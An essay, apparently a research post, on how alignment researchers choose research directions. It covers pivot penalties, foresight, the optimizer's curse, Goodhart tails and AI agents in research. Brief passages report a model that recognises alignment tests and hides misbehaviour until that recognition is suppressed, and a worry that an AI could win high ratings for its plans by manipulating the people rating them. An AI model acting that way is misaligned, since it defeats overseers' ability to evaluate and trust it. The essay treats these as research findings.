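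A threefold drop in hits can come from a smaller drop in citations per paper, because small shifts in a distribution have large effects on its tail. If citations per paper are log-normal with a σ of about 1.07, as Sinatra and colleagues' figures imply, hits would fall from 7.4% to 2.2% if every paper lost about 45% of its citations. A new direction would then have to be about 1.8 times as valuable as the old one to make up for a large pivot. The table below shows how good the new direction would have to be for somebody who starts from the median one.

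| σ for directions | Value at the 90th percentile, compared with the median | Percentile at which a new direction repays a large pivot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 89th |
| 1 | 3.6 times | 73rd |
| 2 | 13 times | 62nd |

Almost any real improvement in direction justifies even a large pivot when σ is 2, but hardly any does when σ is 0.5. The calculation is rough and treats lost citations as lost impact, but it suggests that the penalty for switching overturns the advice only if directions differ fairly little.

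The data don't support the idea that pivots fail more often but make up for it by occasionally producing something extraordinary. The same 45% loss would make large pivots about one-seventh as common as small ones in the top 0.1% of papers, and Hill and colleagues did find large pivots even rarer there than in the top 5%.

Hill and colleagues' COVID-19 data come closest to separating *D* from *E*. In 2020, researchers from many fields turned to the pandemic, a topic whose importance was obvious. Papers about COVID-19 generally had a high impact because there was so much demand for information, but their impact fell markedly the further the authors had moved from their usual work. The gain from the topic was probably larger in citations than in usefulness, since thousands of new papers on the subject needed related work to cite.

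Part of the loss may have little to do with the quality of the work. Researchers who pivot leave behind their reputation and professional network as well as their expertise, and citations depend on all three. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous referee of an earlier version of the paper suggested other explanations, such as delayed rewards and changes in what journals want to publish. The referee also questioned using journals to measure how far researchers moved, and thought the benefits of pivoting needed more study.

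A study of physicists seems to contradict the pivot penalty. Yu, Szymanski and Jia (2021), in *Become a better you*, examined 14,726 authors with at least 16 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society. They divided physics into 67 topics and compared the topics of each author's first eight papers with those of the last eight, on a scale from 0 (the same mix of topics) to 1 (no overlap). They then checked whether the later papers got more citations within two years than the earlier ones, relative to other papers from the same year. Authors who changed direction more were more likely to have seen their citations rise, and they didn't publish more slowly.

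The correlation was 0.78 across groups of authors with similar changes of direction. Averaging over groups removes most of the variation between individuals, so the result shows a regular trend but can't be used to forecast what would happen to any one physicist. The trend remained when Yu and colleagues adjusted for citation rates in each field, so physicists weren't simply moving to fashionable topics. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that physicists brought their existing expertise to a new problem.

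They also acknowledge a survival bias. The data exclude anyone who tried a new field and published too little there, and those are the people the move hurt most. The study also could not distinguish a physicist who had found a promising combination of old and new from one whose field was shrinking.

The two studies also measure different things. Hill and colleagues compare each paper with its authors' earlier work, so a single paper outside their usual area counts as a large pivot, but the next paper after several in a new area does not. Yu and colleagues look only at people who stayed long enough to publish, and they found that large changes probably happened gradually over a career. Both results would make sense if the first papers in a new area do worse and later ones recover, but neither study tested this by following the same people through a move. This explanation would fit another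 finding that Yu and colleagues discuss, that the most-cited tenth of physicists switch topic from one paper to the next less often than others. A physicist can change direction completely with only one such switch, for example by writing eight papers on one topic and then eight on another.

Most people entering alignment are early in their careers, with less expertise to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) analyses 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at a large US research university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's previous degree was in a different subject from the programme. After allowing for grades and other characteristics, the average pivot lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%. A recommender from the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of this penalty,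 although the effect was statistically significant on only two of the three measures of distance between the two fields.

Among students who enrolled, the average pivoter graduated at a rate 10.7% lower at any given time. Pivoters published about as much and were cited about as often as other students. Xiang and colleagues also found no sign that pivoting was a high-risk, high-reward strategy, but they tested this with the top 20% of each cohort, a much broader group than the few cases that matter most in a heavy-tailed distribution. They warn that the true penalty may be larger, because admissions committees had already turned away many of the applicants who would have struggled.

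These losses are small compared with the difference between a median direction and a very good one, unless σ for directions is near the bottom of its plausible range. But all three studies average over people who moved for all sorts of reasons, including boredom, lack of funding and old work that was going badly. The advice to alignment researchers is to move when another direction is much more valuable, and none of the data isolate moves of that kind, except perhaps the COVID-19 papers.

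Citations are also a worse guide to impact in alignment than in physics. A safety technique can matter a great deal if two or three AI companies adopt it, even if few academics cite it, and judging by Shah's account, adoption depends on knowing what else the technique might break. Newcomers lack that knowledge as well as a reputation. But alignment is so young that many of its researchers came from other fields, so newcomers compete with fewer people who have spent decades on the same problem. Changing topics within alignment is probably even less of a disadvantage. Someone who goes from interpretability to scalable oversight keeps working on language models, often with the same tools and colleagues, which is a much smaller change than the largest pivots in Hill and colleagues' data.

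## Can the best directions be recognised in advance?

Research directions could be like lottery tickets, which look much the same before the draw but turn out to differ in value by orders of magnitude. The advice to choose carefully therefore depends on premise 3, that researchers can identify some of the better directions in advance.

### Adding foresight to the model

The model *V* = *D* × *E* in the previous section assumed that everyone knows *D*, the value of each direction. Suppose instead that a researcher has only an assessment of each direction, and that the assessments and the logarithms of the true values are jointly normal with correlation *r*, the researcher's foresight. A direction assessed *z* standard deviations above the average then has an expected value

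e^(σ × *r* × *z*)

times that of a direction with a median assessment. At the 90th percentile, *z* is 1.28.

| Foresight *r* | Gain from picking at the 90th percentile, σ = 2 | The same, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 3.6 times | 1.9 times |
| 0.25 | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |
| 0 | none | none |

Only the product of σ and *r* matters here, so halving a researcher's foresight has the same effect as halving σ. If σ is 2 and *r* is 0.25, choosing a direction at the 90th percentile is worth no more than moving from median to 90th-percentile execution when execution has a σ of 0.5. That gain would barely justify a large pivot, which requires a direction about 1.8 times as valuable as the current one.

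Foresight doesn't have to be very good to be useful. With *r* at 0.5, a direction assessed at the 90th percentile has only a 23% chance of really being in the top tenth, but its expected value is 3.6 times that of a direction with a median assessment.

### Why the top-rated direction tends to disappoint

Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate from among many will usually find that it is worse than estimated, even if the estimates are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, illustrate this with three options that each have a true value of zero. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so the person choosing can expect to be disappointed by that amount. With 30 options, the expected disappointment would be about 2.

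The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average, and to shrink less reliable estimates more. Suppose a researcher's estimates equal the true values plus random error on a logarithmic scale, and the correlation *r* between the estimates and the true values on that scale is 0.5. A direction that looks 100 times as good as the median should then count as only about 3 times as good. If *r* is 0.25, it should count as 1.3 times as good. When all estimates are equally reliable, shrinking them doesn't change which direction comes first, but it does change how much a researcher should give up to switch to that direction.

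This assumes that errors follow a bell curve. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, worked out what happens when they don't. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.) They write an option's rating as *V* + *X*, where *V* is its true value and *X* is an independent error, and then look only at options rated above some threshold *t*. As *t* rises, the outcome depends on the tails:

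- If *X* is heavy-tailed and *V* has a much thinner tail, the expected value of the selected options falls back to the average for all options. Very strict selection is then no better than picking at random.
- If the tail of *X* is thinner than any exponential, as with a bell curve or a bounded error, the expected value keeps rising for as long as better options exist.

More precisely, the first result holds if *X* is *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed, and if for some *p* greater than 1, *t*^*p* × P(*V* > *t*) / P(*X* > *t*) goes to zero as *t* grows. If both are heavy-tailed but *V* has a much heavier tail than *X*, extreme ratings mostly reflect true value.

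This is because very large values are much rarer under a bell curve, where fewer than 1% of values at least four standard deviations above the mean reach five. An extreme rating is therefore most likely to combine a fairly high true value with a fairly large error. With heavy tails, either the true value or the error usually accounts for nearly all of an extreme rating.

For research directions, it makes sense to apply this to the logarithm of value, because errors in judging value probably multiply. In the foresight model, value and error both follow bell curves on that scale, so directions with higher estimates are always better on average. But if researchers are occasionally wrong by a factor of a million, perhaps because a persuasive argument has a hidden flaw, the direction that looks best could be an ordinary one. In the example that Thomas and Kwa plot, mild selection helps, but strict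 selection undoes the gain. A researcher who makes errors like these might do better with a direction that looks good than with one that looks extraordinarily good.

As long as errors are independent of value, selection can't do worse than chance on average. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. They find that strict selection still works even if value and error are correlated, provided both follow bell curves and value varies more. But they give another example in which the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the true value is small. In that case, stricter selection drives the expected value down to zero, the lowest it can go. This might happen in alignment if the directions with the least substance are also the easiest to make impressive. Ngo, for instance, warns that complicated mathematics can hide the lack of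 a core intuition.

### How far researchers agree

Nobody has measured how well researchers can predict which alignment directions will be valuable, because that would require knowing the directions' true value. But if researchers could recognise good work in advance, they should at least agree with one another about it.

In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested this with ten researchers who had six months to four years of experience in AI safety. An AI model wrote 135 research proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

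Discussion alone didn't help, since overall agreement afterwards was 49%. However, when a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, as happened in less than a fifth of judgements, researchers from the other pair agreed 68% of the time. The researchers apparently had some foresight about only a minority of the proposals, and they had some idea which ones.

We can convert these agreement rates into *r*. If two researchers have the same foresight and independent errors, their assessments correlate at *r*², and they agree on a pair with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*r*²)/π. Agreement of 53% then implies an *r* of about 0.3, and 68% implies about 0.7. With so few comparisons, the 53% is compatible with any *r* from zero to about 0.5. Both estimates of *r* may also be too high, because researchers who read the same papers and talk to the same people share some of their errors, and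 shared errors produce agreement without foresight.

On the other hand, choosing between three answers to one question is probably harder than choosing between whole directions, because directions differ more from one another. So people could be better at judging directions in advance than these figures suggest.

Baig and colleagues went through transcripts of the discussions and attributed 17% of the disagreements to somebody misreading the proposal, which more careful reading would fix. Another 21% came from giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty. The largest group, 23%, came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would still work in new situations. An experiment might settle those disagreements, but more discussion is unlikely to.

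### Learning by trying

A researcher with no foresight can still find a good direction by trying several. The chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen directions is in the top tenth is 1 − 0.9^*n*, which is 52% for seven directions and 90% for 22. This favours many short trials over long deliberation, provided that early results show which direction is good. If every direction looks equally unclear after two weeks, the researcher has probably tried one in the top tenth but can't tell which it was.

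Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, found a pattern that fits this approach. A hot streak is a run of unusually successful works close together. For 20,040 scientists, they measured success by citations over ten years and compared how evenly each scientist's papers were spread across topics before and during the streak. Scientists tended to explore unusually varied topics beforehand and then concentrate on fewer. A hot streak was 19.2% more likely to begin when exploration was followed by concentration than at a random point in the career. It was less likely than usual to begin when there was exploration without later concentration, or concentration without earlier exploration. They found the same pattern among artists and film directors.

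The topic scientists settled on was less likely to be the most cited, most popular or most recent of those they had explored. This suggests they were not simply following other people's attention.

A gain of 19.2% is modest, and Liu and colleagues didn't show that exploring causes hot streaks. Somebody who has just made a breakthrough has an obvious reason to stay with the topic, so success may cause the concentration. Liu and colleagues propose that exploring makes a scientist more likely to come across a promising idea, and that concentrating then lets them develop it. If they're right, scientists need to know when to stop exploring, and one person can't work that out from an average over thousands of careers.

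The best choice for one researcher may also be bad for the field. If everyone in alignment trusts the same assessments and moves to the top-rated direction, a mistake in those assessments wastes the whole field's effort. Returns also diminish as a direction gets crowded. Suppose a direction's output grows with the square root of the number of people working on it. If one direction is expected to produce twice as much as another with the same number of people, the field does best when it has four times as many people, which still leaves many researchers on other directions.

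When researchers are distributed so that one more would add the same expected value in every direction, a new researcher should choose by personal fit. Choosing a direction carefully helps to the extent that the field has distributed its researchers badly, or that the person choosing knows something the others don't.

### The turn away from full reverse-engineering

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's team for *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out the algorithms inside neural networks. He thinks people learn research taste mostly from feedback, and that feedback about choosing projects is slow. A researcher may find out within hours whether an experiment was well designed, but can wait months or years to find out whether the project was a good idea. He also thinks people generally become confident in their judgement well before it is accurate. If he is right, junior researchers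 have the least foresight when choosing a project, which they are told is their most important decision.

Nanda's own team also had trouble with this decision. The field grew from a handful of people to hundreds in about five years, and its most ambitious aim was to reverse-engineer models completely. By the time Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, Nanda had concluded that this aim was probably dead. In December 2025 the team described its change of course in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now picks problems that seem important for making AGI safe and measures progress on *proxy tasks*, which are tests on current models that stand in for the real goal.

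The team's main example of a disappointing choice is the *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hoped that each component would correspond to a recognisable concept. The team spent much of 2024 on these tools and measured progress by how accurately a few components could reconstruct the original activity. The accuracy improved, but the team couldn't say how accurate the reconstruction needed to be, and after six months it had learned little about whether the approach would work.

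Proxy tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that classifiers built on these components would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The tools also did badly at removing knowledge from a model, although they were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for. Later, Anthropic's alignment tests found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers suppressed that recognition by adjusting the model's internal activity, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The best adjustment came from comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of investment.

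The team now aims to drop an exploratory project if it shows no sign of working within two weeks. At that rate, the 22 trials in the earlier calculation would take about ten months. The team says it also made the move because newer models behave in more interesting ways, and because many older techniques work poorly on long chains of reasoning and on models that act on their own. It still calls full reverse-engineering "one bet among several".

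Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that methods people don't understand may stop working without warning on future models, and that real understanding is more likely to carry over. He also disputes the claim that the ambitious programme lacks feedback. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour of a small model. His team can explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new models to be easier to interpret. He also accepts that fully understanding neural networks may be impossible, but thinks the benefit would be large enough to justify the attempt.

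Both sides want feedback but disagree about how soon it should come. One commenter on Gao's post thought "promising" should mean that a direction could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, even if progress now looks very limited. A two-week trial would reject many such directions, including some that would eventually have succeeded. The pragmatic team itself cites a project supported by Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is and took a month or two of exploration to produce anything useful. The team thinks that starting with proxy tasks might have led nowhere. It attributes the group's success partly to excellent taste and early access to new models, which most researchers don't have.

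*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 critique, adds that when interpretability methods have to beat simpler ones on a metric, the work that survives is whatever scores well, whether or not it improves understanding. Ngo doubts that researchers can choose this way at all. He argues that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asks whether Newton or Darwin could have done so. His argument counts against premise 3 specifically for directions in the far tail.

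A long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability, by contrast, called the disappointment "entirely foreseeable" and said that was why he had left the field out of a list of open problems in 2021. He may well have had better foresight, but every popular direction has critics, and some of them will be right whenever a direction disappoints. To tell foresight from luck, we would need to know how often their other predictions came true.

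### What AI agents change

AI agents reduce the time and effort that execution takes. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, an interpretability researcher estimates that 6 to 12 months of better tools could make work on one direction three to five times as fast as a year earlier, even if the underlying models stopped improving. If agents also narrow the gap between fast and slow researchers, σ for execution falls and the choice of direction accounts for more of the remaining differences. Researchers can also try more directions before settling on one when each experiment takes less effort.

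AI agents could instead make it less necessary to choose problems carefully. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts that month containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model solved or made progress on about 9% of them, without anyone having to predict which. That rate would be poor if each attempt took a mathematician years, but it is excellent when each attempt takes little effort.

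This worked because mathematicians had already posed the problems, and because people or proof-checking software can check the answers. Some alignment work is similar. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its automated researchers had improved models' scores on benchmarks for ten alignment failures. For deception, their best method beat ideas from experienced researchers, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. But somebody has to choose the problems, by deciding which failures matter and whether the benchmarks measure them.

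*Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a 2026 post, argues that brute force suits research on AI capabilities better than safety research. Developers can measure whether a model has become more capable and try again if it hasn't. Safety researchers can't release a dangerous model to see what happens, and they don't agree on what counts as scheming.

The post also tests how well AI models plan safety research. For each of four recent papers, its authors gave seven models the main finding, hid the follow-up experiments, and asked for up to 64 proposals. Together, the models proposed all eight hidden experiments for the most predictable paper, but only two of seven for the least predictable. The other five connected the finding to a separate technique called inoculation prompting, and no model made that connection unprompted. Some of the models' other ideas were sensible, so failing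 to match a paper doesn't prove poor taste. A commenter pointed out that four papers is a small sample, and that the authors may not have got the models to perform at their best.

Baig and colleagues tested models more directly, on 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher strongly and confidently preferred one. They estimate that experienced researchers would match these preferences 77% of the time. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. As of August 2026, models were much better at carrying out safety research than at judging which research was worth doing.

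Making many attempts without a reliable way to check them also worsens the optimizer's curse. Among 4,000 equally good options, the top-rated one would look about 3.6 standard deviations better than it is. Thomas and Kwa considered a similar case, in which AI models write a huge number of alignment plans and people keep the one they rate highest. Their result implies that this works only if the raters' errors don't have too heavy a tail. A commenter objected that the errors wouldn't behave like random noise, since a sufficiently capable AI could write a plan that earns its rating by manipulating the reader. Thomas and Kwa also doubt that the errors would be independent, because the most ambitious plans are probably the hardest to evaluate. But they point out that some very good work, such as formal proofs, is easy to check.
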